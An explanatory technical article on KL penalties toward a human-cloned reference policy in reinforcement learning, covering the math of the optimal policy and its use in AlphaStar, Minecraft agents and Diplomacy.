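# Keeping a learning agent close to human behaviour: KL penalties as an unwritten part of the task specification

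## What the penalty is and how it fills in what the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. In each situation, the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training makes actions more likely if they brought more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A driving agent's situation is the traffic around the car, and its actions are steering, braking and accelerating. A language model's situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

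People usually write short reward functions. Suppose a driving agent receives 1 for reaching its destination without a crash and 0 otherwise. An agent that drives the whole way in reverse, or on the wrong side of an empty road, receives the same reward as one that drives normally, so trial and error can settle on any of these behaviours. The designers could deduct points for reversing and for driving on the wrong side, but they would discover other omissions only as they appeared.

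Recordings of human drivers contain much of what designers forget to put in the reward. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions that people took in recorded demonstrations. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, call this the simplest approach to imitation. The resulting policy drives forwards, on the same side of the road as its demonstrators. But its errors compound, because each one takes it further from the situations in the recordings, and it cannot improve without more demonstrations from the expert.

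A common compromise combines imitation with reward. Designers first train a model to imitate people and freeze a copy of it, called the reference policy. They then train the agent on the short reward function and penalize it for departing from the reference policy. Language models fit this pattern because a model trained to predict the next token of human writing already imitates human writers.

### The objective and its optimum

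The charge is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single decision, with π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ), summed over the actions a.

The logarithm compares how likely the two policies make an action, and the sum averages that comparison over the actions the agent in training takes. The result is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and swapping the two policies generally gives a different number. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the agent always takes an action to which the reference policy gives probability p, the penalty is ln(1/p) nats. That is 0.7 nats for something people do half the time and 6.9 for something they do once in a thousand times. If p is zero, the penalty is infinite, which rules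 the action out. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so in practice even bizarre actions receive a finite penalty.

Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r] is the expected reward and β, the penalty weight, is the price of one nat in units of reward. In software the penalty usually goes inside the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted β ln(π/π_ref) from the score of each text that their model produced; averaged over many texts, that deduction is the KL term.

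The best policy under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation takes two steps. Merging both terms into one logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / [π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities in square brackets added up to 1. They add up to some other number, Z, and dividing each of them by Z repairs the fault at the cost of a constant:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π∗), with π∗(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

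The constant β ln Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so J is largest only at π = π∗. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole episodes. The optimal agent's probabilities are the human probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

In an invented example, a driving agent comes up behind a slow lorry. It can wait, overtake in the outer lane, or pass on the hard shoulder, and the reward is slightly higher for quicker manoeuvres.

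| Manoeuvre | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.765 | 0.02 |
| Overtake in the outer lane | 0.099 | 1.1 | 0.229 | 0.39 |
| Pass on the hard shoulder | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.006 | 0.59 |

Both columns use the same human data and reward. At β = 0.1, the agent overtakes more often than people do but otherwise drives like them. Its policy is 0.08 nats from the reference policy, and its expected reward has risen from 1.01 to 1.02. At β = 0.02, its policy is 4.2 nats from the reference, its expected reward is 1.16, and it uses the hard shoulder more than half the time.

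People choose waiting over the hard shoulder by 900 to 1. The reward favours the hard shoulder by 0.2, which multiplies the odds of the agent choosing it by exp(0.2/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.02. The switch happens when β falls below roughly 0.029, where the factor passes 900. In general, changing the odds between two actions by a factor of k takes a reward difference of β ln k. An action that people rarely take therefore remains the less likely choice only while its reward advantage is too small to overcome the human odds against it.

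### The reference policy as a second reward

Splitting the logarithm in the penalty gives another form of the same objective:

J(π) = E[ r + β ln π_ref ] + β H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. The agent behaves as if its designers had written the reward r + β ln π_ref and added a bonus for variety. They wrote r. The other term came out of the recordings, and it has a value for every action in every situation, including all those that nobody thought about.

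In the lorry example, the full reward at β = 0.1 is 0.99 for waiting, 0.87 for the outer lane and 0.51 for the hard shoulder, which reverses the order of the written rewards. At β = 0.02 the values are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.06, in the same order as the written rewards.

The entropy bonus also matters, as Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) found in *Sequence Tutor* when they trained a network to compose melodies. Their simplest method added only the log-probability from a frozen, pretrained network to the reward. The optimal policy for that objective is deterministic and always takes the action with the highest total, which works poorly for composing melodies. Deriving the method from the KL divergence added the entropy term, which keeps some variety in the optimal policy. Behind the lorry, an agent without the bonus would always wait at β = 0.1 and always take the hard shoulder at β = 0.02.

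Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most "positive and happy" or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a novel, and fitted a reward model to the choices. The instructions concerned style, and the researchers relied on the second reward, the KL term, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They described the term as "an important part of the task definition" and warned that optimising the sentiment score without it would lead to incoherent text.

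The same formula can also be solved for the reward. Watson and colleagues do this with a cloned policy and a neutral starting policy, and get a multiple of the log-ratio of the two, up to terms that do not change which policy is best. Ideally this reward is positive for actions in the demonstrations, negative for other actions in the same situations, and zero in situations the demonstrations never reached. They then train an agent on it with no hand-written reward. The zero shows a limit of relying on a reference policy, because in situations the recordings don't cover, the clone adds little beyond what its designers built in.

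### Actions with equal reward

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

π∗(a) / π∗(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the optimal agent chooses between a and b in the same ratio as the reference policy, at every β above zero. The reference policy thus fills in what the reward leaves out. Arriving forwards and arriving in reverse both earn 1, so if the cloned drivers arrive forwards 10,000 times for each time they arrive in reverse, the optimal agent does too. With the same reward, the agent keeps left if its reference policy was cloned from British drivers and right if it was cloned from French drivers.

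Even a weak penalty determines how the optimal policy divides probability among actions whose rewards are exactly tied. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the actions with the highest reward. If all successful journeys earn the same reward, the agent ends up choosing among them in the same proportions as humans do. At β = 0 the optimal policy still takes only successful journeys, but it need not match the human proportions, since every way of dividing the probability among those journeys is equally good.

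Exact ties are easily broken, though. If reversing earned 0.01 more than driving forwards, the odds of reversing would rise by a tenth at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.001. A designer who adds a small bonus for speed or fuel economy breaks many ties at once, most of them without noticing.

When an agent acts over many steps, how the formula applies depends on whether chance plays a part in the environment. If it plays none, as when a language model writes a text, "action" in the formula can mean the whole episode. On a road, where other drivers are unpredictable, the formula applies at each step, and the expected total of later rewards minus later penalties replaces the immediate reward. Two turnings that lead to the same destination can therefore differ in value. If one leads into situations from which human drivers seldom reach the destination, the penalties expected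 later lower its value when the agent chooses.

The ratio property describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one automatic sentiment score by drawing many texts from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training texts, their policy still earned clearly less than the best possible reward for its distance from the reference model. Longer training closed most of the gap.

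In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured departures from the ratio. They trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifiable reward (one given by an automatic check), using ordinary gradient steps and no KL penalty. The check accepted the right answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. Since both earned the same reward, the formula predicts that the wrong answer keeps its initial share of the accepted answers, 0.128 on average. When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, the share fell to 0.025. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 0.160, a change within the noise of ten runs, but with a learning rate three times higher it rose by 0.6. These shifts occur because all the problems share one set of network weights, so rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting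 it makes it less likely. Using separate parameters for each problem removed this effect and left a simpler one, in which the more likely of two equally rewarded answers gains share over the other. The experiments show that starting from a human-like policy is no substitute for a KL penalty, though they do not measure how well a penalty preserves the ratio.

### Reference as prior, reward as evidence

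The formula for π∗ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result to get an updated belief. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an actual Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the updated belief about how the reference policy would behave, given that the behaviour turned out well.

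This reading is exact in their example, where the reward r of a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π∗ is the original model's distribution of texts conditioned on their being inoffensive. Other features of the writing change only to the extent that they are correlated with offensiveness. For the driver at β = 0.1, the prior odds are 900 to 1 against the hard shoulder, the evidence favours it by 7.4 to 1, and the updated odds are about 122 to 1 against.

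Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for adjusting language models. Reward maximisation alone puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward fixes this, because the objective does not reward variety. They point to loss of fluency and diversity in earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code. Methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution, but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They therefore argue that the divergence explains the recipe's success. The argument is persuasive for open-ended text, where one wants many different good answers, but weaker for a task with one right answer. They concede that there is a case for caring only about the best output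 in translation or summarisation.

The Bayesian frame separates two mistakes that can look alike in the trained policy's behaviour. The designers may have chosen a bad target π∗, or training may have missed a good one. The reference policy, the reward and β fix the target before training begins, so designers can examine it first by reweighting samples from the reference policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did. This is practical only for targets near the reference, because at larger KL divergences the samples that get large weights become too rare. Ziegler and colleagues found it impractical to draw enough of them.

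The analogy fails on the strength of the evidence. In ordinary inference the data determine how far a belief should move, but here the designer determines it by choosing β. Halving β has the same effect as counting the reward twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related point that the update is modest under a strong penalty. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as β. Their view also doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments at Anthropic.

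### From passive physics to human data

The mathematics is older than its use with human data. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), studied controllers that incur a KL penalty for changing how a system moves, and showed that this penalty makes an otherwise hard optimisation easy to solve. His reference was the passive dynamics, meaning how the system moves when the controller does nothing. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) explained that the controller may impose any dynamics but is penalised for doing so. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, built on Kappen's earlier work on continuous systems and rewrote the control problem as the minimisation of one KL divergence. Their solution is the formula above written with costs instead of rewards, which multiplies the free dynamics by exponentiated negative costs.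 In one of their examples, the free dynamics shuffle toy blocks at random.

That work did not require the reference policy to resemble a person. Jaques and colleagues used a model trained on data as the reference, first for melodies and then for molecules. Before reinforcement learning, their melody network produced tunes that wandered and repeated notes. They based the reward on rules of music theory, and listeners rated the resulting tunes as significantly more pleasing. Earlier projects had also pretrained on data, but they assumed the reward was complete and let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned. Jaques and colleagues assumed the reward was incomplete, so they used it to correct particular faults and relied on the data for the rest. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained under a KL penalty towards a policy cloned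 from human games. The same year Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with a reward fitted to human judgements. Combining the penalty with such a reward became the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Why a trust region does not do the same job

Reinforcement learning software often contains another limit on how far a policy may move, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm, PPO, that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy gathers experience and is then trained on it. PPO removes the incentive to push the probability of any action beyond, typically, 0.8 to 1.2 times its value at the start of the round. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

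Clipping is meant to keep training stable, because experience gathered by one policy is a poor guide to a very different one, and repeated training on the same batch can badly damage the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. A KL penalty used for the same purpose, measured from the policy at the start of the round, did somewhat less well. Methods like these are called trust-region methods, after the region around the current policy where the experience is still reliable.

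Because the zone moves with the policy, it does not limit how far the policy can move in total. In the lorry example, suppose each round ends exactly at the optimum of E[r] − 0.1 KL(π‖π_old), where π_old is the policy from the round before. The exponential factors multiply, so n rounds give the same policy as a single penalty towards the original clone with β = 0.1/n. After one round the agent drives much like a person. After five it has reached the right-hand column of the table, and after twenty it takes the hard shoulder more than 99.999 per cent of the time. A penalty towards the frozen clone at β = 0.1 would have kept that figure at 0.6 per cent however long training continued.

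The formula is the same in both cases, and only the policy used as π_ref differs. Jaques and colleagues describe two related methods that differ from theirs in this way. One used the policy from the previous iteration, and the other used a uniform distribution, which amounts to a bonus for variety. Neither reference contains lasting information about how people behave. Ziegler and colleagues combined both kinds of limit in one system by using PPO as the optimiser and including in its reward a penalty for diverging from the frozen language model. To find out whether an agent has a human reference, one has to check whether the reference log-probabilities in its KL term come from a copy frozen before training or from the last update, because the training code can contain a KL term in either case.

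## Deciding whether the agent needs human play to find the reward

A designer could try to do without a reference policy. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that an agent maximising a simple reward in a rich enough environment would acquire abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence, because it would need them to earn the reward. On that view, human data at most speeds up learning. But they gave no guarantee of how much experience the agent would need, and an agent that never finds the reward has nothing to learn from.

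In a hypothetical example, an agent earns a reward only by making ten correct decisions in a row, each with 100 options and one right answer. If it chooses at random, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If people get each decision right half the time, a policy cloned from them succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work with.

Human data here helps the agent find the reward, which is different from specifying behaviour that the reward leaves open. A KL penalty can do either or both, and a designer needs to know which. StarCraft II is a useful example because the reward for winning is close to what the designers want.

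### Why trial and error fails in StarCraft

In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings, produce armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the agent takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that early choices about which units to build bring a benefit only when the armies meet. This makes it hard to tell which choice helped.

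The reward can also steer an agent away from good strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training discourages aircraft before the agent learns to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps that would show what aircraft can do. DeepMind concluded that a system without prior knowledge had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with strong self-play (training against copies of itself).

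### How AlphaStar used human games

Vinyals and colleagues began by cloning a policy from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much higher-rated players, which raised its win rate against Elite, one of the game's built-in bots, from 87 to 96 per cent. This selection of games also determined whose habits the agent would inherit. On the official matchmaking system, the cloned agents ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

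During cloning, the network also received a summary of the strategy it was imitating, which the researchers called z. It listed the first 20 buildings and units the player built, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The researchers blanked out z a tenth of the time, and the finished agents played without it.

Reinforcement learning started from the cloned policy. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for later wins. For the main agents, the researchers drew a z at random from human games and added pseudo-rewards for following it. One measured how far the agent's build order differed from the human one, and others compared what the two had built by the end. Each type of pseudo-reward was active with 25 per cent probability, so the agent also played many games in which it was freer to depart from the human plan.

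Throughout this stage, training also minimised the KL divergence between the agent and the cloned policy. The formula for the optimal policy shows how this penalty can preserve exploration. As an illustration, we can treat a strategy for a whole game as a single action and set β to 0.5. If strategy A always wins and strategy B always loses, their rewards differ by 2, and the optimal policy multiplies the human odds of A over B by exp(2/0.5), or about 55. If people play A ten times as often as B, the agent plays it about 550 times as often. AlphaStar ran 16,000 games at once for each agent in training, so B would still appear in about 29 of them. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would never play B, even if B would become the better strategy with practice.

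The agents trained in a league, playing against current and earlier versions of one another. Some members, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Main exploiters, which attacked the current main agents, reset to the cloned policy each time a copy of them joined the league. League exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole, reset with a probability of 25 per cent when a copy joined. Each reset let an exploiter begin a new search from the full range of human play. The main agents never reset, so only the penalty and z kept pulling them back towards human strategies. After 44 days of training, the final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

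### What the ablation measured

To find out how much the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures the effect. They used one map and one match-up, with both sides playing the Protoss race, and left out the exploiters. The agent played half its games against its current version and half against earlier ones, and training stopped after 10¹⁰ steps. They scored the results in Elo, a rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other, with zero set at the rating of a bot that never acts.

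| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloned policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The game's own Very Easy bot scores 418 on the same scale, so reinforcement learning from scratch produced an agent much weaker than that bot. Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy (third row) gained only 84 points over cloning alone, and adding the penalty (fourth row) gained another 380. Most of the improvement over cloning therefore came from staying near human play during training. DeepMind's explanation is that plain reinforcement learning concentrates on whichever strategies are easiest to improve, and the neglected ones then look worse and worse.

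However, the experiment does not show how the penalty raised the agent's Elo rating. It may have kept human strategies in play long enough for the agent to master them. It may also have stopped the agent from settling into odd habits that beat its training partners but lose to anyone else. One way to separate these effects would be to remove the penalty once the agent had become strong and see whether its rating fell, but none of the five conditions did this.

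The choice of opponents also matters. They came from full league training or from training on selected human strategies, so all of them had learned from human games. Unlike its rivals, an agent that invented its own style would face unfamiliar opponents in the test. This is unlikely to explain a score of 149, but it could account for part of the smaller gaps.

The training budget also limits the conclusion. At the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 10¹⁰ steps take a little over two days. The first row of the table shows that an agent without human data makes almost no progress in that time, but such an agent might succeed with a hundred times the experience or a better method of exploration.

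### Signs that human data restrained the agent

AlphaStar's interface gave it abilities that people lack. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, and it could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. In one remark about restraint, Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". If so, the reference policy supplied a rule that was missing from the reward, which counted a win the same however the agent controlled its units.

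The evidence for this is thin. It consists of a statement by a professional player who co-authored the paper, and the researchers did not compare the agent with one trained without the prior. They also used a separate layer of software, rather than relying on the prior, to limit the agent to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds.

Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, disputes that the match was even. From replays of the Protoss agent, he estimated that it made 124 useful actions a minute, excluding camera movements, compared with 78 for its human opponents. He also argues that the agent kept some human habits, but that many of its decisions depended on precise control that people cannot match.

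Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *SCC*, also trained a StarCraft agent under a KL penalty towards a cloned policy, using far less computing power. The agent never acted as fast as its interface allowed, which they thought was probably because it had learned from human replays. But its average speed rose during reinforcement learning from about 250 actions a minute to about 400, which is still comparable to top players. This rise shows that a human habit can drift a long way even under a penalty.

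### Whether the penalty blocks new strategies

Liu also makes the opposite complaint, that AlphaStar used too much human data. He counts three uses: the cloned starting policy, the rewards for following z, and the KL penalty. In his view, the rewards for z encourage the agent to imitate people instead of exploring new tactics, and the penalty stabilises training but prevents exploration. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a small reimplementation, repeats the criticism. Neither paper reports an experiment in which removing the human data led to better strategies, and the AlphaStar ablation is evidence against the criticism, at least for short training runs.

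A small experiment shows the trade-off. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes three StarCraft agents that started from a policy cloned from about 18,000 replays and then trained against the game's built-in bots. Two had a KL penalty towards the cloned policy. The third had no penalty but kept training to predict human actions alongside reinforcement learning.

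The agent without a penalty was the least stable in training and learned properly only against Easy bots. It also found the most unusual strategy of the three, a rush in which it produced about ten basic soldiers as fast as possible and attacked in small waves. The penalised agents used more workers, extra bases, flying units and defensive buildings.

| Agent | Wins in 300 games against Medium bots | Wins in 300 games against Hard bots |
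|---|---|---|
| No penalty, continued imitation | 151 | 44 |
| Penalty, reference uses the agent's memory | 168 | 28 |
| Penalty, reference keeps its own memory | 192 | 12 |

The penalty was associated with steadier training and better results against Medium bots, while the rush did better against Hard bots, which none of the agents had trained against. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the agent without a penalty also trained against different opponents and gave less weight to distant rewards, and there was only one agent of each kind.

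The policy networks carry a memory of the game so far, and the two penalised runs differed in which memory the reference policy used. In one run, the reference policy made its predictions from the trained agent's memory, which may become quite unlike anything the reference policy would have produced. In the other, the reference policy followed the same games with its own memory, and training went more smoothly.

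Stronger agents have found new strategies despite a penalty. Wang and colleagues added a penalty explicitly to stop their policy from deviating from humans. In a live match in June 2020, their agent beat a professional champion with large numbers of landed Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Human players seldom used this strategy, and some adopted it afterwards. Professionals who watched AlphaStar also described its play as unusual. A KL penalty compares action probabilities one decision at a time, so an agent can build an unfamiliar plan from fairly ordinary moves. An agent under such a penalty can therefore still discover new strategies, but a designer can't rely on the penalty to keep whole plans human.

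### When human data is not enough

Copying AlphaStar's method does not guarantee that an agent will explore. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, reimplemented it for the Zerg race with 288 graphics processors, whereas AlphaStar used 3,072 specialised processor cores. They cloned a policy from 309,571 replays and applied a KL penalty towards it, but only during the first four minutes of each game. Their agents kept improving, but within five days the league's strategies had very little variety. The agent's play also depended less and less on z as training continued.

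Some important decisions come up perhaps once in thousands of steps. For example, a player who sees the opponent preparing a certain kind of aircraft should upgrade a particular building to unlock the units that counter it. People learn this from the game's instructions and a few matches. Han and colleagues found that their agent failed to explore many such strategies, so they wrote some rules by hand. In a few critical situations, a second KL term penalised the agent for departing from the hand-written choice. They noted that this term could be removed once the agent had explored those situations enough.

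They also trained six more copies of the cloned policy, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started new exploiters from these copies. The resulting agent beat two Master-level players 5–0 and 4–1, though neither player specialised in the agent's race.

Wang and colleagues found a narrower form of the same problem. When winning was their only reward, their exploiters struggled to discover an early attack that human players often use, even though they started from a cloned policy. Rewarding them for following a human build order solved the problem. A reference policy may include a strategy but make it so unlikely that the agent never plays it well enough to win.

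A useful start can require surprisingly little data. Wang and colleagues cloned policies from 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays with the same training settings. All three reached win rates slightly above 70 per cent against the Elite bot, although the one trained on the smallest set soon declined, possibly because it had begun to memorise its examples. The full set gave an advantage only with larger training batches. But these win rates measure general competence, and a small set of games may leave out the rare strategies that matter most for exploration.

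### Go and Minecraft

In Go, human data became unnecessary within about a year. The original AlphaGo cloned a policy from human games and used it to guide a search through possible continuations. Liu recounts that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and could beat the original. AlphaZero then applied a similar approach to chess and shogi, according to *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018).

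An agent can find the reward without human play more easily in Go than in StarCraft. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, both players see the whole board, and a program that knows the rules can work out exactly what any sequence of moves leads to. Search can therefore find a better move than the untrained policy would choose, and the policy can learn from it. In StarCraft, much of the opponent's activity is hidden, and Vinyals and colleagues avoided search because it would have relied on imperfect models of the game.

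Something similar has partly happened in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools in an open world. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to learn from online videos, which show what players see but not which keys they press. They trained a model on a small set of labelled recordings to infer the key presses and mouse movements, used it to label a huge collection of videos, and cloned a policy from the result. Training that policy further with reinforcement learning produced the first reported agents that could craft diamond tools. This task can take a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, and the researchers described tasks of this kind as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

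The researchers added a KL penalty towards the frozen cloned policy during reinforcement learning to protect exploration. The cloned policy's training data included people smelting iron, for instance, but the agent could not use that skill until it had learned all the earlier steps, and by then training might have erased it. Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain early items such as logs and planks and got little further. The researchers started with a fairly strong penalty and reduced its weight as training went on, so that the agent could eventually maximise the reward even if this took it far from human play.

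DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. It learns a model that predicts the consequences of its actions, then practises inside that model. Its result is not directly comparable with that of the agents trained on videos. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions that included ready-made crafting commands, whereas the earlier agents used a mouse and keyboard as people do and went on to make tools from the diamonds. Both projects also rewarded the agent for obtaining items along the way. Still, a better learning method and a simpler set of actions replaced much of what human videos had contributed three years earlier.

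Intermediate rewards are an alternative to human data. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 largely through self-play, using rewards designed by hand, and defeated a professional team under somewhat simplified rules. But any such reward can break ties that its designers overlook, as a bonus for speed does in driving.

### When the penalty can be removed

If an agent needs human play only to find the reward, the penalty is temporary. A designer can reduce it once the agent earns the reward reliably, and may be able to leave it out of the next project if exploration methods improve, computing becomes cheaper, or a faster simulator or workable form of search becomes available. Nobody has yet shown that an agent can reach AlphaStar's level in StarCraft without the penalty, but the obstacle is practical and could in principle be overcome.

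Designers can test an agent by lowering the penalty late in training and checking its reward and behaviour. If the reward collapses, the agent still depended on the reference policy to perform well. If the reward holds and the new behaviour is acceptable, the penalty is no longer needed. If the reward holds but the agent now does things the designers would reject, the penalty was part of the task specification, and they will need to keep it or write down the requirements it was enforcing. When people are the agent's partners rather than its opponents, the reward itself may depend on acting as they expect.

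Better exploration makes human data less necessary for an agent that cannot find the reward, but more necessary for one whose reward omits something. For example, if a driving agent's reward has no penalty for using the hard shoulder, an agent that explores well will discover sooner that the hard shoulder is faster.

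## Deciding whether the agent must act as people expect

An agent playing StarCraft loses nothing by surprising people, because they are its opponents, but a driver who surprises other drivers may cause a crash. An agent that works among people may therefore need human data even if it can learn to get the reward without it.

### Why self-play works against opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a minimax strategy, which gives the best result the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If the game is balanced, a player who follows this strategy does not lose on average against anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that sound self-play methods converge to such a strategy. This is why agents could master chess,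 Go and poker without knowing how people play.

When an agent assumes that a person will play well, the person's mistakes can help it in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which the agent moves first and the person second. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the person blunders. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person plays well, but the person blunders and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

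### Why self-play fails with partners

Coordination can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can pull over to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and earn 1 each. Otherwise they block each other and earn 0. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and learns either to always keep left or to always keep right, and it earns the maximum either way. But an agent that has learned to keep right earns 0 with British drivers, because they keep left.

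More training doesn't correct this. The agent already earns the full reward with copies of itself, so it can't learn from training that people do something else. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the problem would remain even with infinite computing power and memory. A complex task may contain many such choices. Twenty independent either-or choices allow about a million combinations, all equally good among copies, and people may use only a few of them.

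Language is the clearest case, since agents that invented their own signals would almost certainly not arrive at English. Carroll and colleagues cite a second case, from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents trained together learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

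A KL penalty towards human behaviour can make an agent choose the human convention over an equally good one, but in self-play the penalty has to be strong enough. Suppose that 99 per cent of drivers keep left, and that the agent trains against a copy of itself under the penalty. If the copy keeps right, the agent earns 1 by doing the same. With β at 0.1, the penalty for always keeping right is only 0.46, so keeping right is stable, and both copies do it 99.5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.92. The agent then keeps left some of the time, which makes keeping left more rewarding for its copy, and both end up on the left. The change happens at a β of about 0.12, below which the side the agents settle on depends on where training starts.

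### Diplomacy with and without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and a player can hardly win without such help. In the no-press version, players may not talk, so they can show their intentions only through their moves.

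DORA, an earlier agent by some of the same researchers, learned by self-play from a random starting policy and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with other players, as expected from the convention argument.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a version of DORA that started from a policy cloned from human play, but its moves still became less like human moves as training went on. In the narrow-road example, two copies that begin on the human side have no reason to leave it, because neither gains by switching alone. In Diplomacy, however, many small changes help an agent that is playing with copies of itself.

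They therefore kept a penalty towards the cloned policy in place throughout training, using a method called piKL that Jacob and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2022. On each turn, piKL searches for a good policy by simulating many rounds of choices by all the players. Written with β for the penalty weight, which the researchers call λ, a player's policy in round t is

π_t(a) ∝ exp( [Q_{t−1}(a) + β ln π_ref(a)] / (κ_{t−1} + β) ).

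Here Q_{t−1}(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned given the other players' choices in the rounds so far. The temperature κ makes the policy more varied in early rounds and shrinks towards zero as the search continues. Once κ is negligible, the right-hand side becomes π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β), the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The new element is that every player in the simulation follows the rule, so Q is calculated with opponents and allies who also stay near human play.

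piKL uses a single β both to model the other players realistically, which requires a high value, and to choose good moves for the agent, which requires a low one. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two uses in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of the search, every player draws a β at random from a set of values that represent different types of player. The agent then chooses its actual move with a low β. It thus treats the others as more human-like than itself, which is reasonable because they don't know its type.

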